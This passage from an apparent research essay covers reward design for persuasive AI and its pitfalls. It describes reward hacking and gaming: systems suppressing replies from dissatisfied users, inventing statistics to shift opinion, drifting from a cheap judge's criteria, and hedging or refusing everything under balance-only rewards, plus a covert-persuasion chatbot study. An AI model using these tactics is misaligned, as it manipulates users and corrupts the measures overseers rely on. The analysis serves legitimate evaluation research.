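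That warning applies to reflective endorsement as a target. A system could justify almost any pressure on the resident by predicting, perhaps correctly, that the resident will be grateful, and the pressure itself can make the prediction come true. Anthropic's rule is less vulnerable to this problem because it tests for objections. A persuader that has shaped someone's standards will tend to make them approve, so their approval is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If they object despite that influence, it is good evidence that something did.

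Objections can also be misleading. A person who has just given up a cherished conspiracy theory may be upset at having been wrong and blame an honest conversation. This is a reason to investigate objections before penalizing the system for them, and Anthropic calls its own rule a heuristic.

Both documents state intentions. An earlier edition of OpenAI's, the *Model Spec* (2025), said that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it.

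### When most people do not answer

Suppose a developer settles all of this and surveys 1,000 people a month after the system persuaded them. Only 400 reply, and 340 of those (85%) approve. The result looks precise, because the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points if the 400 were a random sample.

The 600 who didn't reply may differ from those who did. If all of them disapprove, true approval is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. If all of them approve, it is 94%. The answers alone can't narrow this range, and neither would surveying a million people with the same response rate. Neither extreme is likely, but people who felt manipulated could easily be the ones who ignore a message about the system, and so could people who were merely bored.

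In training, the missing answers become something a system can exploit. Compare it with a second system, whose survey gets 800 replies, 640 of them approving:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from 1,000 people | 400 | 800 |
| Approval among those who replied | 85% | 80% |
| Lowest possible true approval | 34% | 64% |
| Highest possible true approval | 94% | 84% |

A reward based on replies favors the first system. It would also favor any habit that made dissatisfied people less likely to answer, such as ending conversations unpleasantly with those who seemed unconvinced.

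Counting every missing reply as disapproval would reverse the ranking, with approval at 34% against 64%. It would also encourage systems to beg people to fill in the survey, or to befriend them so that they feel obliged to. A better remedy is to pick some of the nonrespondents at random and pursue them with payments and phone calls. Suppose the developer picks 60 of the 600, reaches them all, and finds that 30 approve. The best estimate for the whole group is then 340 + 300 = 640 out of 1,000, or 64%, with a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. If 20 of the 60 never respond, the estimate could shift by up to 20 percentage points, depending on how they would have answered.

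## Choosing a target when the question is one of values

When a resident and an AI discuss whether the city should adopt the charge, the resident's approval after the fact can still serve as a target, but systems that argued for opposite sides might both earn it. Developers who want a more informative target have several options, all of which depend on how much of the question is about facts.

### Which parts of the question have answers

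Traffic counts will eventually show whether the charge cut traffic by 10%, so a model can be rewarded for accuracy or calibration on that question, but no count will show whether the city was right to adopt the charge.

Developers can still score part of this second question. Suppose two residents agree that the charge would cut traffic by 12% and cost a regular commuter $500 a year. Each decides by adding up what they care about:

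support = (weight on traffic × 12) − (weight on cost × 5),

where the 5 stands for hundreds of dollars. The first resident gives both weights a value of 1, gets +7 and supports the charge. The second gives cost a weight of 3, gets −3 and opposes it. A developer can grade the 12 and the 5 once the results are in, but has nothing to grade the 1 and the 3 against.

New facts can still change which side someone takes. If better evidence put the traffic cut at 20%, the second resident's total would rise to +5, and they would switch sides without changing their values. So a change in support doesn't prove that a system has tampered with what someone cares about.

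People also disagree about which questions are factual and which are about values. A resident who thinks public roads should be free to everyone rejects adding up costs and benefits at all, so no weight on cost properly expresses that view. Using the $500 average already involves a value judgment, because it treats $500 as the same loss for a night cleaner as for a lawyer. Some words also both describe and evaluate. Asked whether the charge falls unfairly on poorer drivers, one grader might calculate its share of their income and mark the question as factual, while another would say that the word "unfairly" makes it a moral question. Having supporters and opponents write the list of factual questions together will show the developer where these disputes are, though it won't end them.

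Philosophers disagree about whether the weights themselves could be right or wrong. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so the second resident might be mistaken to care so much about cost. Anti-realists deny this. Some think moral claims express attitudes, and others think their truth depends on a person's or a society's standards. They can still criticize the resident for being inconsistent or for relying on factual errors. Realists can accept accuracy as a target in principle, but they need some way to find the answer, and they disagree about congestion charges too. If a developer labeled "the city should adopt the charge" as true, training would reward agreement with the developer.

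### Teaching the facts, or both sides

The most cautious option is to reward only factual accuracy and understanding, and let the resident decide how much each consideration matters. This assumes that the list of facts is fair and that people will apply their own values once they know them. A system can exploit the first assumption by dwelling on asthma and saying little about the cost to commuters. It can also add moral pressure, which this reward ignores, so any slant from earlier training would remain. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) cites research in which training models to be truthful itself made them lean left.

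A developer could also base the reward on how well the resident can state each side as its supporters would, which is known as the Ideological Turing Test. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists it among the company's aims for what Claude writes, but a developer could apply it to the listener instead. After the conversation, the resident writes a case for the charge and a case against it. Supporters compare the first case with one by a real supporter and guess which is genuine, and opponents do the same with the second. If judges can't tell the resident's case from the real one, they will pick it about half the time. As in a two-sided test of understanding, developers can reward the lower of the two scores so that the system has to teach the neglected side.

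This option assumes that there are two sides and that ordinary supporters are good judges of their own position. An economist's argument about pricing scarce road space might fail the test because few supporters talk that way. A system could game the test by teaching slogans or a paragraph to memorize, though a transfer test would catch some of this. The test also doesn't stop a system from teaching both cases well and then pressing the resident to choose one.

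### Measuring equal help

Developers already measure whether their models give equal help to opposing sides. Anthropic's method, Paired Prompts, gives a model two requests on one topic from opposing political positions. A second model checks whether the replies match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic still included a section on even-handedness in a June 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

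The main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed on only 85%. But a consistent grader can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, which uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering one side more fully. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity the most.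 It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of bias, a figure that is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

Phan and colleagues point out that OpenAI grades answers one at a time and doesn't compare the help that each side gets. Their own test uses 50 pairs of counterparts, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asks a model to argue for and against each. One score, which they call Sentiment Consistency, measures whether the framing and tone match within a pair. The other, Helpfulness Consistency, measures how fully the model answers. These are results for some of the models they tested, including one they trained themselves, along with scores on Anthropic's prompts:

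| Model | Matching framing and tone | Helpfulness | Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look even-handed on Anthropic's prompts but do much worse on framing. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms it attributed to Christianity itself. When asked for the same criticism of Islam, it refused to make a general attack and attributed the harms to governments, extremists and particular interpretations. Someone who saw only one of the replies might find it reasonable.

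The helpfulness score doesn't measure whether a model helps both sides equally. It averages the quality of individual replies, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score about the same as one that half-helped both.

Independent researchers have found that such scores also depend on the language and wording of the prompts. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The prompting language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But 88% of all the variation came from differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language, to the same model. A reward based on one reply would therefore mostly reflect the phrasing of the request.

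In a separate check of opposing requests, their main grader rated 14.5% of pairs uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. Three graders from different developers put the even-handed share between 85.9% and 97.2%, although they agreed on which topics were worst. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports similar instability on a standard political questionnaire, where the instructions, language and answer format each significantly affected the political positions eight models appeared to hold.

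### Turning equal help into a reward

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on roughly 1,000 prompts. For half of them, the reward depended only on how helpful the answer was. For the other half, a judging model placed each answer between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness,

where balance is highest at the midpoint between the two examples. Because the scores are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer that helps nobody earns nothing.

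The researchers combined the two kinds of reward because a model can game either one alone. A model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge and refuse on every topic, while one rewarded only for helpfulness adopts whatever slant the user asks for. When the researchers tried Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness on Claude models, they saw a milder version of the first problem. The instructions improved the framing but lowered helpfulness by about as much.

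The midpoint is only as fair as the two examples, which another language model wrote. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the model learns a midpoint that leans right. Someone also has to decide which topics count as counterparts, and the pairs came from American politics. Phan and colleagues tested only single replies, so their tests could miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

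Training a model on prompts like those in a test can also make the test less informative. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model on 3,240 new prompt pairs, generated from the categories in Anthropic's dataset, and then measuring the result with Paired Prompts. A high score after such training may partly reflect familiarity with the format.

Equal help does not stop a persuasive AI from deceiving people, since a system that invents one poll of the neighbors for supporters and another for opponents has helped both sides equally. It also does not ensure that residents hear equally from both sides. If ten operators pay the system to promote the charge and one pays it to oppose the charge, residents will hear far more from one side, however evenly the system serves its clients. Equal help is also a better target for how people weigh their values than for the forecast.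 If the evidence supports a forecast of 70%, an equally strong factual case for "no" would mislead people.

### Aiming for no net movement

A developer worried about political influence might reward a system for leaving average opinion where it was. This assumes that the starting opinions deserve protection, even if some of them rest on factual mistakes. An average can also stay still while the people behind it move a long way. Suppose four residents rate their support for the charge at 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100:

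| Effect of the system | Support afterward | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nobody's mind | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 22.4 |
| Hardens everyone's view | 10, 30, 70, 90 | 50 | 31.6 |
| Draws everyone toward the middle | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 50 | 11.2 |
| Reverses everyone's view | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | 22.4 |

All four systems would earn full reward. Adding a penalty for any change in spread would catch the second and third but miss the fourth. Penalizing every individual change would catch all three of these, but a system could then earn the most reward by saying nothing useful. It would lose reward for telling the second resident about the 20% traffic cut, even though that resident would want to know.

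### What a deliberative poll provides

Informed people will change their minds, so another approach is to find out which changes a fair process would produce. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organizers survey a random sample of the public on a set of proposals. They give participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the proposals in small groups, and let them question experts with opposing views. Then they repeat the survey. The change in average opinion is meant to show how the public's views would change if people had the time and information to consider the issue.

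*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 as a standard for judging AI influence. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, none of which was told to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one group of proposals with their model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

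About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Talking to an AI tended to raise support for the same proposals that deliberation had. This association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals and the others, but didn't appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of the qualities they judged.

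On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations but fell by 0.13 in the original polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. The rise in spread also didn't differ significantly from the change in the travel group.

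### Why matching the polls is a poor training target

Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not treat DeliberationBench as something to optimize. One reason is that an AI can move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means. Suppose a poll on the congestion charge raised support by 7 points, and a developer rewarded a system for matching that figure. The system would earn full reward for a false claim about the neighbors that raised support by the same amount. The training target would still be attitude change, with the poll instead of the operator setting the direction and amount. A system could also memorize the results, since there are only 65 proposals.

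The other reason is that an AI might sometimes do better than the poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the briefing materials left out. The researchers therefore want someone to investigate each large difference before blaming the model, and they are particularly concerned about differences that benefit the company that made the model.

The researchers also acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely free of bias. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll.

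Two large polls held with Meta suggest that falling spread in people's answers is a weak standard. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of people who deliberated with control groups who only answered the survey twice. Spread fell on nearly every question in the control groups, so some convergence comes just from asking again. Among people who deliberated, spread rose on 28 of 71 questions in the 2022 poll and on only 4 of 44 in the 2023 poll.

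The researchers instead propose measuring how much the order of people's views changes relative to one another, which they call opinion mixing. In the example of the four residents, hardening or softening everyone's view keeps them in the same order, while the last system reverses it. Compared with the control groups, deliberation made people's order afterward match their earlier order less closely on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. But random answers would weaken the match even more, so a system rewarded for mixing could earn its reward by confusing people.

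Deliberation also has social effects, which a benchmark based on it will reflect. In a third event, Goyal and colleagues found that groups shifted toward the side their members had voiced more support for, as did participants who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers justified their positions, but the measure of justification counted examples and anecdotes, which can be moving without being representative.

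Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a collective will does not exist apart from the procedure used to find it. A deliberative poll measures what a particular sample thinks about a fixed set of options after a particular process. Revel and Pénigaud would use the results of polls and AI tools to help a public examine its views, and they warn against treating AI-generated group judgments as binding.

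### Rewarding a statement the group will accept

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system designed to write statements that a whole group will approve. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election, then shows people the leading drafts to rank for themselves. They criticize the winning draft, and the system revises it.

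The researchers trained both models on ratings and rankings from earlier participants. The study's experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. The experiment comparing the machine with human mediators had 439 participants, and group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had a financial incentive but weren't professionals.

Opinions moved too, although the training target was approval of the statement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60. This gap grew by about eight points on average, but didn't grow when people only read one another's opinions. The revised statements gave minority views slightly more weight than their share of the group, yet people still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

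In a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, so the result isn't the informed judgment a deliberative poll aims for. The machine doesn't check facts either, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that misinformed opinions may produce a misinformed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the system as focused only on finding common ground among people who are already informed.

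A system can win approval by saying very little. Almost every resident would accept "The city should consider the needs of everyone who travels", which doesn't say whether to adopt the charge. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups, but a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), warns that optimizing for approval in very large groups might produce short, bland ones. It proposes finding agreement in groups of ten, then combining the groups' statements in stages so that people can check each step.

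*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas didn't hold that discussion should be organized to produce agreement. A resident who still opposes the charge after a fair discussion hasn't failed at anything, but their dissent lowers the reward.

More recent work tries to reduce the effort that deliberation takes. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that a machine can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. A city could hear from residents who would never attend a meeting, but residents who leave the discussion to a representative may learn nothing about the charge or why their neighbors disagree with them.

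## Combining targets and auditing the result

Each target misses something that another one measures. A resident can reach 70% by copying a number, or approve of a conversation that left out important information. Developers will therefore often want to use several measures in one training run. They have to decide how to combine them, how to collect them thousands of times, and how to check whether the trained system helps people.

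The main target depends on the question. For the resident's traffic forecast, a developer can build the reward around the Brier score. For the question of whether the city should adopt the charge, the main target would be two-sided understanding or later approval.

### Four messages about the charge

Suppose four versions of the system each send a message to a resident who starts at 50% when the evidence supports 70%. The first version invents a statistic about falling traffic. The second gives true facts, but only ones that favor the charge. The third presents the evidence on both sides and states how uncertain the forecast is. The fourth asks questions that guide the resident through the same evidence.

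| Message | Final belief | Attitude change (points) | Expected Brier loss | Understanding (illustrative) | Retention gap (illustrative) | Approval (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated statistic | 95% | 45 | 0.273 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One-sided true facts | 90% | 40 | 0.250 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Balanced evidence | 70% | 20 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Guided questions | 65% | 15 | 0.213 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

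The values in the last three columns are guesses of the lower score on a two-sided test, the gap in retention between weak and strong replies, and approval of the method after disclosure.

The table lists the messages in order of attitude change. Ranking them by Brier score reverses that order, except that balanced evidence still ranks slightly ahead of guided questions, which leave the resident five points short of 70%.

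### How the weights pick the winner

The simplest way to combine measures is a weighted sum, but the raw scores have very different ranges. A message here can gain at most 0.04 on the Brier score, while understanding can vary by almost a full point. If a developer added the two without weighting them, seven extra percentage points on the test would more than offset the penalty for pushing the resident from 70% to 95%.

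One remedy is to divide each measure by the best result available, which is 45 points for attitude change and 0.04 for Brier improvement. The weights then decide the winner:

| Weights | Fabricated statistic | One-sided facts | Balanced evidence | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change only | **1.00** | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Half attitude change, half approval | 0.55 | **0.69** | 0.67 | 0.47 |
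| Half Brier, half approval | −0.23 | 0.25 | **0.95** | 0.77 |
| Half Brier, half understanding | −0.23 | 0.15 | 0.75 | **0.92** |
| A quarter each for Brier, understanding, retention gap and approval | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.75 | **0.76** |

Every message ranks first under some set of weights. A company that wants to persuade people and keep them satisfied might well choose the second row, and training would favor the one-sided message. In the last row, lowering approval of the guided questions from 0.60 to 0.55 would put balanced evidence ahead. No experiment can determine how much understanding justifies a slightly worse forecast, so developers should publish their weights and check whether small adjustments change the result.

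In real training nobody knows the best available result in advance. A common method, *GDPO* (2026), instead standardizes each measure within a group of responses to the same prompt, then adds them up. This puts the measures on the same scale but magnifies trivial differences. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight correct answers, one of which scores 0.01 lower on a secondary measure such as length. After standardizing, that answer is penalized more than a wrong answer would be in a group that was half wrong.

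Standardizing can also undo the guarantee of a proper scoring rule. Suppose a developer waits for the traffic counts and standardizes the four messages' Brier scores. If traffic falls by 10%, as it does 70% of the time, all four losses are small and standardizing stretches the differences. Otherwise, the losses are far apart and standardizing shrinks the differences. On average, the one-sided message then scores 0.35, the fabricated one 0.32, balanced evidence −0.19 and guided questions −0.48. The developer can avoid this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by its spread, or by scoring beliefs against a trusted forecast of 70% instead of the outcome.

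### What to make a gate

A weighted sum of scores lets a system offset failure on one target with success on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a model will collect the easiest points while its correctness declines. *FACES* (2026), which describes training for emotional support, replaces the sum with a formula that caps the total at the lowest of three main scores.

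A gate is stricter because a message that fails it can't earn any positive reward. A gate against false claims would therefore rule out the fabricated message under any weights. But in the second row of the table, the one-sided message would still score highest. To put balanced evidence first, the developer would need another gate that requires the strongest facts on each side.

A gate suits a condition that no other benefit should outweigh, provided the checker is reliable. A ban on false claims meets both requirements when the system has to work from a fixed file of evidence. Approval doesn't, because it arrives weeks later and many people never answer. The score for failing the gate also has to be lower than any score an honest conversation can earn, which it wasn't in the tutoring reward.

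The system learns almost nothing from a gate that nearly every conversation fails, because training compares conversations' scores and nearly all of them would be the same. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* reports identical scores with an ordinary reward for the final outcome, where all four attempts at a scenario received the same reward in 21% of cases overall and in about 35% late in training. Developers can first train the system on examples that pass the gate, so that some of its own attempts pass too.

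Secondary measures can still conflict with the main one among the conversations that pass. Leng and colleagues trained models with a main score for each task and secondary scores that counted in full only if the main score was at least one-half. On writing tasks, more than half of the secondary scores' influence eventually contradicted the main score's ranking. Dropping the secondary scores raised math results by 7.9 points but lowered writing results by 5.3. Their solution changes the secondary scores only as much as needed to ensure that a response with a lower main score never gets a higher secondary one. On average, it outperformed both seven existing methods and dropping the secondary scores. A persuasion developer could use it to reward approval when forecasts are equally good, without letting approval make up for a worse forecast.

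### A measure the training never sees

Because a system can score well by gaming its reward, developers need at least one measure that plays no part in it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such a measure in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a cheap language model as the judge, grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the two judges' grades rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's grade then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's grade fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Consistent strictness by the stronger judge wouldn't by itself explain these declines, because it would lower the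 grades at every step.

Randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the damage. With half left out, the largest model's grade on the scientific questions late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% when all the criteria were used, but this was still 16.4 points below its peak. Changing the test questions from step to step makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent it.

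*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a system may also exploit the reward from the start, or raise it without worsening the task results. Developers should therefore watch the held-out measure for a decline and also compare it with its level before training.

For the resident's forecast, a developer could train on the Brier score and understanding, with a gate against false claims, and keep the retention gap out of the training target. The developer would stop training if the gap began to shrink. If the developer has used the gap to choose between versions of the system, the final test needs fresh replies, just as it would need fresh questions if the held-out ones had been used this way.

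### Asking, simulating and probing listeners

Training may need tens of thousands of conversations, and developers have three main ways to measure the listener in each one. They can use all three to train for attitude change as easily as for a better target.

The first is to ask people for their belief after every message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* sorted 84 people's answers into two patterns. One group of 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the persuader's position on average. The other 40 shifted a lot early on, then moved partway back, ending about 44 points closer. A developer could use these reports to learn which messages move people most, or to reward each message for reducing the squared distance from 70%. A message that brought the resident back from 90% to 70% would then earn a reward. Frequent questions may change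 the answers, so some listeners should report their belief only at the beginning and end.

Simulated listeners are cheaper, but their errors are large enough to hide the difference between the one-sided message and the balanced one. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people sought everyday advice from a chatbot that had a hidden aim in some conversations. Four language models then predicted each person's final belief from the transcript and the starting belief. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. The best model's root-mean-square error was 20 points out of 100, compared with about 22 for predicting the average shift for everyone.

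Shen and colleagues also tried nine scores from existing tests for manipulation or persuasion. Only one, an overall persuasiveness rating, correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was just 0.14. So a manipulation detector can help enforce a gate, but it can't replace measuring belief.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, simulated each of 391 people who had read Reddit comments on topics such as weight-loss drugs. The simulated listeners changed their minds more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. Without people's real starting beliefs, the models failed to predict their final ones, and details of personality and background didn't consistently help. With the real starting beliefs, five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction. But none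 could rank the comments by how convincing people had found them, which is a serious defect because training depends on ranking messages correctly.

Repetition alone also persuades some simulated listeners. In the belief-tracing study, a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true", or "false", moved ordinary language-model listeners more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition moved the listener 89 points and GPT-5 moved it less than one. The researchers built another listener that tracks probabilities for several connected beliefs, and repetition was the least effective of six persuaders on it. When they replayed real people's conversations, this listener's error was only slightly smaller than that of the ordinary ones (0.143 against 0.145), so its advantage in predicting individuals is unproven. Developers can at least test simulated listeners with the repeating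 persuader and reject any that it persuades.

The third way is to read a simulated listener's belief without having it speak. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, software copies the conversation after each turn and adds three yes-or-no questions about whether the persuader understands the listener's worry, whether it is persuasive, and whether the listener is becoming more open to the proposal. For each question, the software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and subtracts one from the other. It then discards the copy. Each turn's reward is the change in the average of these differences since the previous turn. These rewards add up to the overall change from start to finish, so dragging out the conversation earns nothing extra.

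The researchers combined this reward with one for the final outcome. Simulated listeners fully accepted the proposal in 35.8% of test conversations without the probes, 52.5% when the probes had a weight of 0.5, and 30.0% when they had a weight of 1. The weight of 1 had appeared best during training, and the researchers found that it was worst only when they used separate test scenarios. Asking open questions raised the probe reward most, while spelling out a practical plan was most strongly associated with acceptance.

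As used here, the probes make a system more persuasive. A developer could instead use them to check whether the listener knows the main objection to the charge or feels pressured, and reward the system when the pressure falls. The study suggests the pressure question but did not test it. Probing a listener's forecasts would be harder, because in 83% of readings one answer led the other by more than 95 percentage points. A probe that so often reads as near certain can't distinguish a listener who is 70% confident from one who is 95% confident.

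### How many people the final test needs

None of these substitutes can show what happens to people, so the last step is a randomized trial. Suppose one group talks to the trained system, another talks to the original model, and the developer wants to detect a difference of 0.02 in average Brier loss. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.25, the number of people needed in each group is

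n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.02² = 2,450.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If a fifth of the participants drop out, the developer has to recruit about 3,060 per group.

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Distinguishing the one-sided message from the balanced one, a difference of 0.04, would take about 610 people per group. Balanced evidence and guided questions differ by only 0.0025, so distinguishing them would take about 157,000 per group, and a developer would have to choose between them on other grounds. Taking account of each person's starting forecast would reduce the 2,450 to about 1,250 if losses before and after the conversation correlate at 0.7. All these figures assume that participants forecast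 many unrelated events.

To check a gate on false claims, a developer can have reviewers read a random sample of conversations. If they find no false claims in 300 conversations, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all conversations contain one that the reviewers would catch.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines that can serve as a checklist on matters such as what to randomize and how to keep one group's treatment from reaching the other. But randomization doesn't establish that the measured result represents the claimed benefit, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out. For example, a trial can show that residents forecast better without showing that they understand the charge.

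### Eight weeks of ordinary use

A trial that pays people to discuss the charge also provides little evidence of what a system does when they can discuss anything. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this difference directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight. For one group, the chatbot was instructed to argue briefly against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

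| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Equivalent change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But even people who heard the arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The passages naming basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation in the covert group, compared with 212 in the open group.

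Timing also explains some of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect only immediately afterward, while many people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks before being measured. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening to raise the subject in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. The chatbot's instructions were also deliberately restrained, and it had no special training in persuasion, so a determined company might achieve a larger effect.

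A system trained on a better target could likewise improve forecasts by 0.04 among paid participants but do almost nothing for a city where few people ask about the charge. Developers therefore need to measure how often such conversations happen as well as how much each one helps.

Rewarding the total improvement across all users would give a system an incentive to bring up the congestion charge when someone asks for a dinner recipe. In the field experiment, even brief and infrequent arguments made people rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. A developer can remove the incentive by rewarding only conversations in which the resident raised the subject.

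## Whether a better target makes optimized persuasion legitimate

A trial showing that people forecast better after talking to a trained system can't settle the process-based objection, which concerns how training selected the system's methods. Whether a better target answers that objection depends on what makes influence manipulative, and philosophers disagree about that.

### The objection in steps

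Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, defines manipulation in a way that applies readily to training by reward. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), he writes that a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have to do so. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk calls this the indifference view and extends it to designs that have a function, even if nobody intended them to be manipulative. A video recommender's function, for example, is to keep people watching, so it will offer an extremist video if that works, whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch it.

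Applied to persuasive AI, the objection runs as follows:

1. Influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect on a person and the choice of means disregards whether they reveal reasons to that person.
2. Training by reward aims a system at an effect on listeners and selects messages by how well they produce it.
3. Selecting messages by their effect disregards whether they reveal reasons.
4. A new target changes which effect training selects for, but training still selects by effect.
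5. So a persuasive AI trained on any of the five targets is manipulative.
6. Manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.
7. So optimized persuasion needs some further justification, whatever its target.

Klenk doesn't hold premise 6, because the indifference view treats manipulation as morally neutral in itself. Klenk suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents influence young children by means other than explanation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the premise. It follows the common view that manipulation is wrong in itself, but that other considerations can sometimes outweigh this.

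Premise 3 matters most for the choice of target. It is plainly true of attitude change but less obviously true of understanding, where training selects for a grasp of reasons.

### Hidden influence and induced mistakes

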